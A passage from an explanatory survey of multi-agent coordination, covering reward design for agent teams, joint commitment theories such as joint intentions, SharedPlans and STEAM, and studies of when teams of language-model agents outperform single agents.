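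Without diminishing returns, a shared goal can make the worst equilibrium much worse. Suppose ten agents split the cost of a 100-dollar server, although a 1-dollar server could serve them all. A selfish agent would switch, because it would pay at most 1 dollar instead of 10. An agent that cares only about the group's total cost would stay, because the other nine would still need the old server and the total would rise from 100 dollars to 101. The group saves money only when the last agent leaves. Chen and colleagues show that the loss in games of this kind has no upper limit when agents fully share the goal.

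### Rewarding agents for what they add

Developers can also reward each agent for its marginal contribution, V(a) − V(a₋ᵢ), instead of for the group's total. In a group of a hundred, the total rises and falls mostly because of what the other 99 do, so an agent can learn little from it about its own work. Rewarding the marginal contribution removes much of that noise. Vickrey–Clarke–Groves payments apply the same logic to agents' reports instead of their work. However, someone has to estimate what the group would have achieved without each agent.

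This reward doesn't remove traps, because it has the same equilibria as a shared goal. When agent 1 does X and agent 2 idles, neither gains by switching, because agent 1 earns 1 whether it does X or Y, and agent 2 earns 0 whether it does X or nothing.

An alternative is the Shapley value, which averages an agent's marginal contribution over every order in which the agents could have joined. Two agents on the same task each get half its value. In the example, agent 2 would now earn 0.5 by duplicating X. This would cut agent 1's reward for X to 0.5, so agent 1 would switch to Y for a reward of 1, and the total would reach 2.

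Shapley value rewards can also keep agents in an inefficient division of work. Suppose two agents can each do either of two tasks, worth 10 and 4. If both do the larger task, each receives 5 and neither would gain by switching to the smaller one, so their total stays at 10 instead of the possible 14. With marginal-contribution rewards, each would receive 0 on the shared task and would gain 4 by switching.

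*Utility Design for Distributed Resource Allocation* (2018) gives a formula for the worst equilibrium under different reward rules when returns diminish, and applies it to both of these. The best rule also depends on what agents can see. *Deriving the Pure Price of Anarchy for Networked Resource Allocation Games* (2026) considers tasks that differ in value and count only once, however many agents do them. It proves that marginal-contribution rewards give the best worst-case guarantee for many kinds of information networks (which agents have information about which others).

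### Correcting an agent's local objective

In a large project, an agent can usually judge its own part more easily than the whole. For example, a programmer can test a module without knowing how a change to it will affect the rest of the program. In *Local Work, Global Progress*, Ilin and Richtárik (2026) describe a method for getting good joint results from such agents and prove how quickly it works.

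Let x be the group's current solution, and let F(x) be its loss, a measure of how bad it is. Agent b owns one part of the solution, x_b, and has a local objective L_b that scores only that part. If the agent replaces x_b with a candidate u, the true change in the group's loss is

f_b(u; x) = F(x with u in place of x_b) − F(x).

The correction is the part of this change that the local objective misses:

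R_b(u; x) = f_b(u; x) − [L_b(u) − L_b(x_b)].

An agent that adds the exact correction to its local score ranks its options by their effect on the whole group. The correction has to differ between options, because adding the same number to all of their scores would not change their ranking.

Suppose two modules can each use an old format (0) or a new one (1), and the joint loss is F = (1 − x₁) + (1 − x₂) + ¼(x₁ − x₂)². Each module's tests give it a local loss of L_b(u) = u, which favours the old format. If both start with the old format, the joint loss is 2. Switching one module lowers the joint loss to 1.25, a change of −0.75, but raises that module's local loss by 1. The correction needed to make the local change match the joint change is −0.75 − 1 = −1.75. Without it, an agent would keep the old format however long it searched.

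The full method repeats four steps:

1. **Search.** All agents start from the same frozen solution. Each makes a set number of private attempts to improve its own part, guided by its local objective and an estimate of the correction.
2. **Verify.** A program that can calculate F checks how much each agent's best proposal would lower the group's loss by itself.
3. **Merge.** A coordinator accepts a compatible set of proposals that lower the loss.
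4. **Update.** Agents learn about any new interactions that the checks revealed, which makes their next corrections more accurate.

Two proposals that each lower the loss can raise it when both are accepted. If F = (1 − x₁) + (1 − x₂) + 3x₁x₂ and both parts start at 0, the loss is 2. Changing either part to 1 lowers it to 1, but changing both raises it to 3. The basic version of the method avoids this by sorting the parts into κ groups so that no two parts in the same group can affect each other. The gains within a group then add up, and the coordinator accepts the proposals from the group with the largest total, which is at least 1/κ of the gains from all groups combined. For example, if part 1 interacts with parts 2 and 3, and their proposals gain 4, 3 and 2, the coordinator accepts the proposals for parts 2 and 3, for a total gain of 5.

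In a more flexible version, the coordinator checks combinations of proposals and accepts the best one, even if some of the proposals in it interfere with each other. With three agents, there are at most seven combinations to check. For larger teams, the coordinator can start with the best group and keep adding the proposal that helps most.

### How fast the method converges

Let Δₖ be the gap between the group's loss after k rounds and the lowest possible loss. Ilin and Richtárik prove that, on average,

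Δₖ ≤ (1 − α)ᵏ Δ₀ + (B/α)[1 − (1 − α)ᵏ], where α = μq/κ.

The first term shrinks by the same proportion every round, and that proportion depends on three numbers, μ, q and κ. If each agent changes only its own part, the total improvement available is at least a share μ of the remaining gap. Each agent's search finds at least a share q of the improvement available to it. The merge then keeps at least 1/κ of what the agents found.

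With μ = 0.43, q = 0.66 and κ = 3, α is about 0.095. If the corrections are exact, on average at most 37% of the original gap remains after ten rounds. If all the proposals were compatible (κ = 1), this upper bound would be less than 4%.

The second term comes from errors in the corrections. It approaches B/α, the error floor, where

B = (1/κ) Σ_b (q δ*_b + δᵁ_b).

Here δ*_b is the correction's error for agent b's best possible candidate, and δᵁ_b is its average error for the candidate the agent actually proposes. Errors for other candidates don't matter. Longer searches raise q but can't bring the floor below Σ_b (δ*_b + δᵁ_b)/μ. Agents that misjudge their effect on others need better information, which more thinking time can't replace.

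The theorem can't guarantee a result better than the floor, but a group may achieve one. An error does no harm unless it changes which candidate looks best. In a simulation with six simple search programs, the starting gap was 58.6. Small errors in the corrections changed no decisions, and every run reached the best solution. Larger errors left average gaps of 3.1 to 30.0, and quadrupling the length of each private search made essentially no difference. Without corrections, the runs stalled at an average gap of 31.

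The theory also suggests that agents should work alone for longer between rounds of synchronising when synchronising takes more resources relative to private work. In the simulation, the recommended number of private steps between rounds rose from 1 when synchronising took no resources to 35 when it took the same resources as 100 steps.

### Robots that must not collide

Ilin and Richtárik tested the method on a routing problem. Nine robots have 48 time steps to cross a 16 × 16 grid with walls. Three GPT-OSS-120B agents each write the commands for three robots. The loss is the sum of the arrival times, plus 100 for each collision and a large penalty for each robot that doesn't arrive. Each agent's local objective covers only its own three robots.

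The agents receive the correction in their prompts. When the verifier finds a collision between two agents' robots, it reports the pair, and from then on each agent can see the other robot's current route. In one run, two agents' robots collided at step 11. One of the agents moved its robot to a different route of the same length, which lowered the group's loss from 244 to 144, the best possible. That agent's local loss stayed the same, so only the correction gave it a reason to prefer the new route.

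The table shows how many runs on two maps ended with a safe plan (every robot delivered and no collisions), and the average final gap. The last column is for a larger problem that combines both maps as two floors of a building, with 18 robots and six agents in each team.

| Method | Safe runs on the two maps | Gap, map 1 | Gap, map 2 | Gap, two floors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Team with corrections, basic merge** | 40 of 40 | 5.9 | 7.2 | 13.1 |
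| **Team with corrections, best combination** | 40 of 40 | 5.4 | 12.8 | 18.2 |
| **Team with corrections, unchecked merge** | 39 of 40 | 5.0 | 10.1 | 15.1 |
| **Team without corrections** | 2 of 20 | 313.1 | 181.4 | 494.5 |
| **One agent controlling every robot** | 39 of 40 | 12.0 | 19.5 | 28.6 |

The agents without corrections did their own parts well. On the first map, they delivered all nine robots in every run, and without the collision penalties their average gap would have been only 3.1. But every plan contained one to five collisions, all between robots of different agents. In 6 of the 10 runs, each agent soon had its robots taking the shortest routes without hitting one another, so the agents had nothing left to improve by their own standards, and the collisions remained. The verifier could reject a harmful change, but it couldn't suggest a helpful one.

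The agents without corrections also couldn't see the other agents' robots, so the comparison doesn't show how they would have done with a full view of the map and a general instruction to avoid collisions. The single agent had a full view and nearly always found a safe plan, though a less efficient one.

Any two agents' robots could collide, so the basic merge accepted only one agent's proposal per round. On the first map, it discarded at least one other useful proposal in 79 of the 121 rounds that made progress. Accepting the best checked combination of proposals cut the average search time by about 30%. Merging all proposals without a check gave no significant speed-up and made the plan worse in 32 of 185 rounds on the first map and 37 of 148 on the second.

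Most conflicts came early. In the first round, when nearly every agent was changing its routes, 34 of 58 pairs of proposals conflicted on the first map and 19 of 56 on the second. Once the plan was safe, usually no more than one agent had an improvement. The corrections also became more accurate as the agents learned about more collisions. Their average error fell from about 100 points in the first round, the equivalent of one unknown collision, to a few points within six or seven rounds.

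The theoretical bound held in every round of every run with a checked merge, but it was loose, ending at 30 to 60 times the actual gap with κ = 3. Using the share of gains each merge actually kept reduced this to 3 to 7 times. The evidence comes from one model and two small maps, and Ilin and Richtárik have not tested the method with language-model agents on software, where a program's exact loss is much harder to calculate.

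The method also takes the first division of work as given, since the experimenters decided which agent would control which robots. And it assumes that some agent can always improve an imperfect solution by changing only its own part. That assumption fails for the group stuck with agent 1 on X and agent 2 idle. Six of the routing runs with corrections ended in such traps, all within 3 points of the best plan. A software team could meet a more serious trap if two modules share an interface that works only when both change at once. Even with perfect corrections, the two agents would have to plan the change together, or the group would have to accept a worse program until both had finished.

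## What does a joint commitment add to a shared goal?

When two agents change the two sides of an interface at the same time, each depends on the other until both have finished. Suppose agent A is rewriting the module that sends data to use a new format, and agent B is rewriting the module that receives it. Each rewrite takes ten hours and is useless without the other. After two hours, A discovers that the new format can't work and moves on to another task. If B doesn't find out, it will spend eight more hours on a module that will never run.

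The agents share a goal, and B's time counts toward it, so if A discovers that the work is no longer worth doing, it has a reason to tell B. But A has to think of this and judge that the message is worth sending. Even if A never discovers anything, B can't take A's silence to mean that the work is still worth doing, so B may keep stopping to ask, or give up because it suspects that A has given up. A joint commitment addresses both problems because it gives A a duty to report the discovery, and B can rely on that duty.

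### A convoy of two

*On Acting Together* (Levesque, Cohen and Nunes, 1990) gives the example of two drivers, A and B. A leads the way until B knows how to get home. Both intend to do this, and each knows that the other does, but that isn't enough to keep them together. If A realises that he doesn't know where B lives, he has to give up the goal of leading B there, and nothing stops him from speeding away. If B recognises the road, he can pull over and enjoy the scenery. Either driver may also wrongly believe that one of these things has happened. For example, when A makes a turn, B may conclude that A is lost and make other plans.

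Their solution is the joint persistent goal. It relies on mutual belief, which is like common knowledge except that the belief may be false. A and B have a joint persistent goal p, which they hold for some reason q, if three conditions are met:

1. They mutually believe that p is not yet true.
2. They mutually believe that both of them want p to become true.
3. They go on mutually believing that each has p at least as a weak goal, until they mutually believe that p is true, that p is impossible or that q no longer holds.

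An agent has p as a weak goal if it is still pursuing p in the ordinary way, or if it has privately concluded that p is true or impossible and wants to make this mutually believed. Later versions of the theory add the case in which p has become pointless because q no longer holds.

The weak goal fixes a flaw in a simpler definition, which required both agents to keep wanting p until they mutually believed it was reached or impossible. An agent that privately learns that p is impossible can't go on wanting it, so it would break the commitment just by learning this. Under the final definition, A no longer has the goal of finishing the new format after its discovery, but it does have the goal of telling B, and its one message saves B eight hours.

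Levesque and colleagues prove that a joint commitment also commits each member individually. If agents A and B have a joint commitment, B can't drop the goal just because it suspects that A has, and must keep working until it learns something about the goal itself. Levesque and colleagues argue that this persistence is rational because B knows that A will tell it if the work becomes futile, and because the project would collapse if every member quit at the first doubt. A later paper, *Teamwork* (Cohen and Levesque, 1991), says that an agent accepts the overhead of teamwork in return for sharing the load in a way that survives certain failures and misunderstandings.

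The theory's conditions for a joint commitment are demanding. A and B don't have one if B suspects that A doesn't share the goal, or even if B believes that A suspects B of not sharing it. Levesque and colleagues also assume that agents can always reach mutual belief, but the two generals problem shows that they can't do so by exchanging messages that might get lost.

### Plans and conventions

A joint commitment to a goal doesn't settle how the agents will reach it. A and B could both be committed to the new format and still build incompatible versions of it. The theory of SharedPlans starts from the plan instead. Grosz and Kraus (1996), in *Collaborative plans for complex group action*, give the example of Kate and Dan, who decide to cook dinner. Kate will make the appetizer, Dan will make lasagna, and they will make dessert together. To have a collaborative plan, they need:

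- mutual belief in a recipe, meaning a way of doing the task, which may be incomplete at first;
- individual intentions that the dinner get made, and that the other succeed at their part;
- a plan for each part, made by one person (the lasagna) or by both (the dessert).

Kate doesn't need to know how Dan makes lasagna, but she does need to avoid using the only suitable pan when he needs it, and to speak up if she sees a conflict coming. Grosz and Kraus build the plan from what each member believes and intends, whereas Levesque and colleagues define a joint attitude of the group.

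The two theories can recommend the same message for different reasons. Suppose scouts have finished inspecting a position and the rest of their group is waiting to advance. In joint intentions theory, the scouts report because the group's current task is over. In SharedPlans, they report because they want the group to advance and it can't do so until it knows that the scouting is finished. The SharedPlans approach takes more reasoning but can justify more messages. For example, the scouts would also report where the enemy is, because the others need to know that to choose their positions.

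In *Commitments and conventions*, Jennings distinguishes a commitment, which is a pledge to do something, from a convention, which sets out when an agent should reconsider its commitments and what it should then do, including how to treat its teammates. Jennings objects that Cohen and Levesque's joint intentions theory builds one convention into the meaning of commitment. Separating the two would let designers change the convention without changing what it means to be committed. For example, one group might let its members drop a goal only when it is reached, impossible or pointless, while another might also let them drop it when something better comes along.

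Jennings's own model, joint responsibility, adds a commitment to the agreed plan. Agents must re-examine the plan if it won't produce the intended result, if they can't carry it out or if someone has carried it out wrongly. In the interface example, A might find that its chosen library is unsuitable. The agents would still have the same goal, but B would need to know that the plan had changed.

### When a message is worth its cost

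These theories describe what agents should want their teammates to know, but they don't account for the burden of sending messages. Milind Tambe had to account for it when he built STEAM for simulated helicopter teams used in military training. His earlier pilot agents followed coordination rules written for particular situations, and they failed in ways the rules didn't cover. One commander flew home alone after a battle, leaving the rest of the company behind. In another run, the only scout crashed into a hillside and the others waited indefinitely for its report.

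STEAM gives every agent a general model of teamwork, based mainly on joint intentions. The agents confirm a joint commitment before starting a team task, and can end the task only by updating the team's shared beliefs. They also keep track of which roles a task needs. If the team loses a scout it needs, it commits to repairing the plan and looks for a replacement. Tambe reports in *Towards Flexible Teamwork* that the 283 rules for this behaviour carried over unchanged from one helicopter task to another, though a simulated soccer team used only 110 of them.

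When an agent learns that a task is over, STEAM applies the same test as in the earlier scheduler example: a message should save more than it costs. Let C_c be the cost of a message, τ the probability that some teammate doesn't already know, and C_mt the cost if one doesn't. The agent should send the message if

τ × C_mt > C_c.

Suppose a message takes A and B 15 minutes in total to write and read. The table shows how the rule applies when A discovers that the new format can't work.

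| Situation | τ | C_mt (hours) | τ × C_mt | Send, if C_c = 0.25? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **B probably won't notice, and has 8 hours of work left** | 0.9 | 8 | 7.2 | Yes |
| **B's tests have almost certainly shown the problem, with 8 hours left** | 0.05 | 8 | 0.4 | Yes |
| **B's tests have almost certainly shown the problem, with 1 hour left** | 0.05 | 1 | 0.05 | No |

Tambe's pilots don't announce each waypoint when visibility is good, because everyone can see it and little depends on it. They do report enemy tanks, even though their teammates have probably seen them too, because the consequences could be so serious if one pilot didn't know.

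A may also be unsure whether the format is unworkable. If δ is the probability that it is, and C_n the penalty for a false alarm, the rule becomes δτC_mt > C_c + (1 − δ)C_n. With δ = 0.3, τ = 0.9, C_mt = 8 and C_n = 3, the left side is 2.16 and the right side is 2.35, so A shouldn't tell B to stop. In such cases, STEAM lets A warn B that the task may fail. This is less useful than a definite report, but it doesn't make teammates abandon good work.

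Tambe compared STEAM with "cautious" teams that always communicated and "reckless" teams that communicated only when the stakes were high. The cautious teams completed the same missions as STEAM but sent 10 to 20 times as many messages, and with more than six or seven agents their simulations could no longer run in real time. A reckless team got stuck on its way to the battle even under normal conditions because its members didn't send a message of medium importance. But in one transport mission, a reckless team succeeded with one or two messages, far fewer than STEAM sent. When the transport helicopters arrived late, only the reckless team went wrong.

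STEAM used only rough estimates (low, medium or high) of the quantities in its rule. Tambe's comparisons show that the rule was better than two crude alternatives, but not how close it came to the best possible rule.

### Measuring what commitment is worth

Pynadath and Tambe built a model to answer that question. The team's shared goal is a single reward function,

R(s, a, σ) = R_A(s, a) + R_Σ(s, σ), with R_Σ ≤ 0,

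where s is the state of the world, a is what the agents do and σ is what they tell each other. Messages can only cost the team something directly. Keeping a joint commitment earns nothing by itself, so the worth of a commitment rule is the difference it makes to the team's average total reward.

Pynadath and Tambe first asked how hard it is to find the best team behaviour. More exactly, given a description of the problem, can any set of rules for the agents earn at least a given total within a given number of steps? The answer depends on what the agents can observe and what messages cost. The table uses four standard classes of problem:

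- **P:** a computer can solve the problem in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square.
- **NP:** a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time.
- **PSPACE:** a computer can solve the problem with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.
- **NEXP:** a computer can check a proposed solution in exponential time, which may double each time the problem grows by one unit.

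A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as anything else in it.

| What the agents observe | No messages, or messages at a cost | Free messages |
|---|---|---|
| **Each agent observes the full situation** | P-complete | P-complete |
| **They observe it fully only by combining what they see** | NEXP-complete | P-complete |
| **Even together, they may observe only part of it** | NEXP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
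| **They observe nothing** | NP-complete | NP-complete |

No method can solve every NEXP-complete problem in polynomial time. The difficulty comes from agents acting on different information. If an agent acts five times and sees one of two signals before each action, it can have 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32 = 62 different histories. With two possible actions after each history, it has 2⁶², or about 4.6 billion billion, possible policies. The best action after one of A's histories depends on what B would do after each of its own histories, which depends in turn on A's policy. A planner therefore can't choose these actions one at a time.

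When messages are free, agents lose nothing by sharing everything they observe, since extra information can't make a team's best plan worse. If they do, they all have the same history, and the problem becomes planning for a single agent. That can still be hard, but without the extra difficulty of planning for a team.

These results also show that joint commitments are useful when agents see different things and sending messages uses time or other resources. The best policy is also hardest to find under these conditions, so a simple rule may be worth using even if it is sometimes wrong. When all the agents can see that the task is over, they don't need to tell each other, and when messages use no resources, they can share everything without a rule about what to report.

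### Too much talk or too little

To measure how often such rules are wrong, Pynadath and Tambe simulated two helicopters, Escort and Transport, flying across enemy territory. Escort can destroy a radar unit hidden somewhere on the route. Transport has to fly low, at half speed, until it knows the radar is gone. It may see the radar's destruction itself, or Escort can send it a message. The team gets a higher reward the sooner the helicopters arrive. They varied the penalty for sending the message and how easily Transport could observe the radar's destruction, each from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1.

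They compared four rules with a "locally optimal" one, which calculates whether reporting at the moment of discovery would raise the team's average reward. Under the rule based on Jennings's work, the agent always reports. Two of the other rules are versions of STEAM, one with a low and one with a medium estimate of how much the team loses if Transport doesn't know about the discovery.

| Rule | Average loss | Largest loss |
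|---|---|---|
| **Always report (Jennings)** | 0.161 | 1.000 |
| **Never report** | 0.160 | 0.700 |
| **STEAM, low estimate** | 0.063 | 0.587 |
| **STEAM, medium estimate** | 0.083 | 0.587 |

Always reporting did no better on average than silence. It sends too many messages when messages carry a large penalty and Transport would probably see the radar's destruction anyway, while silence does worst under the opposite conditions. Jennings had found that reporting reduced wasted effort, and Pynadath and Tambe confirm this over a wide range of conditions, but not all.

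STEAM cut the average loss by about half or more, but its rule is too rigid because, for a given message cost and level of visibility, it either always reports or never does. The better rule also depends on how far Transport still has to fly, since a message that is worth its cost early in the journey may not be near the end. With the medium estimate, STEAM sent too many messages when message cost was high and Transport was unlikely to see what had happened. When visibility was fairly good (0.7), it sent none under either estimate, even when message cost was low enough to make them worthwhile.

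A full search of all possible policies found a strategy that none of the theories recommends. When Transport has a good chance of seeing the radar's destruction, Escort should wait one step and watch. If Transport speeds up, Escort can stay silent, because speeding up shows that Transport already knows. This strategy beat the locally optimal rule by only 0.011 on average, and it took more than 150 minutes to find, compared with less than 5 seconds for the locally optimal rule. In larger problems even the locally optimal rule may take too long to calculate, while STEAM's rule takes the same short time whatever the problem's size.

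The simulation covers one decision about one message, and assumes that messages arrive instantly and without error. Within those limits, it shows that a joint commitment isn't always worth honouring. In many of the conditions tested, the best policy sometimes leaves the team without mutual belief that its task is done.

### Commitments that software can carry out

Language-model agents usually make commitments in conversation, and the messages take time to write and interpret. In *GenCoord*, Zhu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) replace the conversation with a short list of actions that a program can execute. They tested the method on pairs of agents in the video game Minecraft. In one task, agent A knows that a customer has ordered a crafting table, and agent B knows which of them has to make it. A should hand over planks if B has to make the table, and the finished table if A has to make it.

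The agents reach and carry out a commitment in four steps:

1. **Propose.** A's model writes the steps A will take and the steps it wants B to take afterwards.
2. **Respond.** B's side adopts the requested steps, or, in tasks that allow feedback, can reject them or propose an alternative. A then revises its proposal.
3. **Resolve.** A program checks that the two sets of steps fit together, for example that A will deliver the item B needs. If they do, they become a commitment.
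4. **Execute.** Software carries out the steps in the game.

Under the commitment, A owes B the delivery of the planks unconditionally, but B owes the finished result only once it has received them. If the planks never arrive, B isn't at fault.

Zhu and colleagues trained small models (0.8 billion parameters) to use this format, and compared it with ordinary conversation and with JSON, a common data format, which held the same information under full-length labels. Models using each format succeeded on all 128 test tasks. The table shows how much communication each format needed in a separate timing sample of 40 tasks.

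| Format | Tokens generated | Bytes sent to partner | Median time to commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Short action list** | 79 | 76 | 2.27 s |
| **JSON** | 268 | 303 | 7.07 s |
| **Conversation** | 266 | 1,061 | 7.13 s |

Compared with conversation, the short format cut the time to reach a commitment by 68% and the traffic between agents by 93%. JSON expressed the same commitments but took almost as long as conversation, so most of the time saved came from writing less, not from making commitments explicit. With a larger hosted model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, conversation used 2.8 times as many output tokens as the short format, but the average time saved was only 30%.

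Making the commitment explicit had two other benefits. A complete request already specifies what B should do, so an ordinary program can act on it without calling B's model, which saved 0.3 to 0.8 seconds. Agents could also commit to several steps at once. On types of task not seen in training, this raised success from 91.3% to 98.1% and cut the average number of decisions from 2.91 to 1.98. However, the game worlds didn't change unexpectedly during a task, so the experiments don't measure how hard it is to revise a long commitment when circumstances change. Joint intentions theory was developed to solve that problem.

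The software checks fulfilment by inspecting the agents' inventories and the objects in the game instead of relying on what the agents report. It first confirms that B received the promised planks, and records the delivery so that it still counts after B has used them. It then confirms that the promised result exists. A separate check tests whether the original task succeeded, including whether the right agent did each part.

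Agents can fulfill a commitment and still fail the task. When Zhu and colleagues deliberately gave DeepSeek agents the wrong feedback about who should make the item, the agents formed 403 commitments in 480 trials and fulfilled every one. They delivered the right product each time, but the wrong agent had made it, so none of the trials succeeded. In another experiment, models had to work out the assignment from a written description. Of the 2,198 failures after agents had formed a commitment, 2,181 came from faithfully carrying out the wrong assignment and 17 from errors in execution.

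## Do teams of language-model agents with one goal get more done?

A team can keep every commitment and still waste resources, because one agent might have done the same work with fewer. Suppose that in an hour, one agent solves a problem 30% of the time and a team of ten solves it 90% of the time. If the ten agents worked independently instead, at least one would succeed with probability 1 − 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 97%. So if a program can recognise a correct solution, teamwork has lowered the success rate. One agent working for ten hours might also have beaten the team.

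Studies of agent teams make three comparisons that people often confuse:

- **A team against one agent with the same budget.** This tests whether it is better to divide the computation among several agents or let one agent use all of it.
- **A team against independent agents in parallel.** The experimenters keep the best of the independent results, so this tests whether communication adds anything to having more attempts.
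- **A team with more time or money than its rival.** This shows what extra resources can buy, but not whether a team is the best way to spend them.

All the studies below give the agents in a group the same task and vary only their number, arrangement or the model they run on. None compares a shared goal with private goals, so they can't show how much of a team's success comes from sharing a goal.

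### One agent with the same budget

In *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested 260 configurations across six benchmarks, five arrangements and three families of models. They varied only the model and the way agents coordinated, keeping the prompts, tools and computing budgets the same.

A single agent's performance alone was the most reliable predictor of whether coordination would help. Above a certain level of solo performance, extra agents were unlikely to improve the result. On two benchmarks of software and command-line work, this threshold correctly predicted the effect of coordination in 94% of configurations. One likely reason is that a strong agent leaves little room for improvement. If it already solves 95% of tasks, a team can gain at most 5 percentage points, and each handover can introduce an error.

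Kim and colleagues present the threshold as a practical rule, not a general law. Their full statistical model identified the best arrangement in 87% of the configurations held back for testing, but it explained only 37% of the variation in results.

In a smaller study, *Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent*, Dylan, Brennan and colleagues (2026) found no clear benefit from a common arrangement of agents. A planner set sub-goals, an executor chose each action and a critic stepped in when progress stalled. All three ran on the same 7-billion-parameter model. One automatic search improved the team's prompts and another improved the prompt of a single executor, each using the same total number of model calls.

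On 134 household tasks in a text-based simulation, the team succeeded 76.9% of the time and the single agent 75.4%. This difference of two tasks is well within chance, and the team made 1.8 times as many calls per task. On a set of shopping tasks, the team scored lower than the single agent (0.185 against 0.245), though this could also be due to chance. The search left the planner's and critic's prompts empty, and most of the improvement over the original agent came from a better prompt for the executor. With two to three times as many calls during the search, the team only matched the single agent.

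Gao, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *SwarmBench*, report much better results for a different arrangement, in which one model acts as a manager. It breaks up the task, creates sub-agents, chooses a model for each from a pool and combines their results, but it can't use tools or do the task itself. Ten models tested as managers averaged between 25 and 50 on 400 problems of eight kinds. Six models from the pool, each working alone, averaged between 18 and 24.

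Some of that difference comes from using stronger models as managers. But Claude Haiku 4.5 also did better as a manager, averaging 33.1 against 23.8 alone. Its biggest gain was on questions about large collections of documents, where it scored 40.4 as a manager and 16.1 alone. It did worse as a manager on file downloads, scoring 34.3 against 40.1 alone.

These scores do not control for spending, so part of the managers' advantage may come from a larger budget. Spending is unlikely to explain all of it, because more expensive runs were not reliably better on five of the eight kinds of problem.

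The two studies may also disagree because their tasks differ. Dylan and colleagues' planner, executor and critic all consider the same small decision, so the team uses extra computation to get several opinions from one model. SwarmBench's sub-agents can work on separate parts of a task at the same time. Its document problems average more than 200,000 tokens, and a sub-agent that reads only a few documents has much less to keep track of than an agent that reads them all. The manager can also pick a model suited to each part, whereas Dylan and colleagues deliberately used one small model throughout.

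A single agent may also be unable to make good use of more time. In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave agents running on Qwen3.8-27B a machine-learning task that a program scores out of 100. Agents working alone averaged 52.0 points after six hours and 52.7 after twelve. Two agents working together for six hours, also twelve agent-hours, raised the average by 5.4 points. Wang and colleagues varied session length on only this task.

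### Two agents in one maze

Dividing information between agents can also make a task harder. *The Collaboration Gap* (Davidson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) compares one agent with a pair of agents at solving mazes on a 6 × 6 grid. Each agent in the pair sees a copy of the maze with about half the cells hidden, and the two copies together show every cell. The pair must agree on every move. The agent working alone gets both copies.

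The score is the share of the route that the agents complete. If the shortest route is 8 steps and they stop 2 steps from the goal, they score 0.75. Nearly all of the 32 models scored lower when paired with a copy of themselves than when working alone. The drop was especially large for some small models trained to imitate bigger ones. Davidson and colleagues think the limit of 50 messages per pair is unlikely to explain the drop.

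In one failed attempt, two Grok 3 agents described positions in a maze with pairs of numbers. One meant row then column, and the other read them as column then row. Nothing revealed the mistake at first, because the start (1, 1) and the goal (5, 5) are the same in either order. Both agents were trying to solve the maze and reported what they saw, but they lacked a shared way to describe positions.

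Performance depends heavily on which model speaks first. When a stronger model wrote the opening messages and a weaker one then took over, the pair recovered much of the lost performance. The weaker model may mostly need an early agreement on how to describe the maze. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may agree on terms more easily.

A high success rate can also hide poor coordination. *Beyond Task Success* describes pairs of agents playing a cooking game where, in some kitchens, either agent could finish the meal alone. The pairs often completed their tasks even though they repeated actions, responded to requests late or never fulfilled them, and relied on a checking program to correct their mistakes. Prompting agents to think about their partner's beliefs reduced some of these problems but did not reliably remove them.

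### Ten small teams or a hundred separate agents

Wang and colleagues' main experiment compared teams with independent agents on 12 tasks, ranging from writing fast code for graphics chips to formalising a mathematical proof. A program can score every attempt at these tasks. Each agent worked for 12 hours. Team members had the same task and a forum for sharing notes, but no manager or assigned roles.

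The best of ten teams of ten agents beat the best of 100 separate agents on 10 of the 12 tasks. The best team scored 27% higher on average. More than half of that gain came from the mathematical proof task, where the best team scored 54.8 and the best separate agent scored 19.0. Without that task, the average gain is about 12%.

Ten teams of ten agents also beat a single team of 100 on all four tasks where Wang and colleagues compared them, by 8% to 30%. On two of those tasks, the team of 100 did worse than the best of 100 agents each working alone.

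A simple model explains why medium-sized groups do best. Suppose the scores of teams of k agents follow a bell curve with mean μₖ and standard deviation σₖ. A budget of B agents pays for B/k teams, and the best of them can expect to score

V = μₖ + σₖ a_N, with N = B/k.

Here a_N is the average maximum of N draws from a standard bell curve. It is 0 for one draw, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for a hundred. The table applies the formula to the machine-learning task.

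| Use of 100 agents | Mean score | Standard deviation | a_N | Predicted best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **100 separate agents** | 52.1 | 11.8 | 2.51 | 81.7 |
| **Ten teams of ten** | 79.0 | 8.5 | 1.54 | 92.1 |

The teams benefit less from having many attempts, but each attempt is so much better that they still score higher. The formula predicts an advantage of 12.7%, and the measured advantage was 17.0%. A single team of 100 makes only one attempt, so a_N = 0 and its expected score is its mean. It would need a much higher mean than a team of ten to make up for that, but on all four tasks the score fell as the team grew from 64 agents to 100.

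The model is less accurate when scores don't follow a bell curve. On 9 of the 12 tasks, it correctly predicted whether teams would win. The results for large teams are tentative because each size had only one to five runs. In teams of 64 and 100, the forum's index showed only the newest and unread posts, which may have made it harder to build on older work.

Communication improved results beyond what extra attempts alone achieved. On the machine-learning task, one team of ten averaged 79.0, while the best of ten separate agents averaged 69.1, and the same pattern held on 8 of the 12 tasks. Team members mostly posted what they had tried and how it scored, often with tags such as WIN and FAIL. In one run, six of eight teammates resubmitted another agent's new best solution within ten minutes. This copying spreads progress quickly in a small team, but Wang and colleagues think it also makes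 a large team settle on one approach too soon.

Teams did worse when one agent managed them, assigning all the work while the others could not talk to each other. On the three tasks shown, these managed teams also did worse than separate agents. On one of these tasks, the best of ten managed teams scored 68.4, while teams without a manager averaged 76.5. Workers had to wait for instructions and could learn of each other's discoveries only through the manager. That matters more in a search for one best solution than in SwarmBench's document problems, where sub-agents need each other's findings less.

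Teams can also be an alternative to a better model. A team of ten Qwen agents costs about as much as one or two GPT-5.6 Sol agents. Qwen teams that cost as much as five GPT-5.6 Sol agents outperformed them on four of eight tasks. Teams of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash agents clearly helped on hard tasks but added little on tasks a single agent already did well, which fits Kim and colleagues' threshold.

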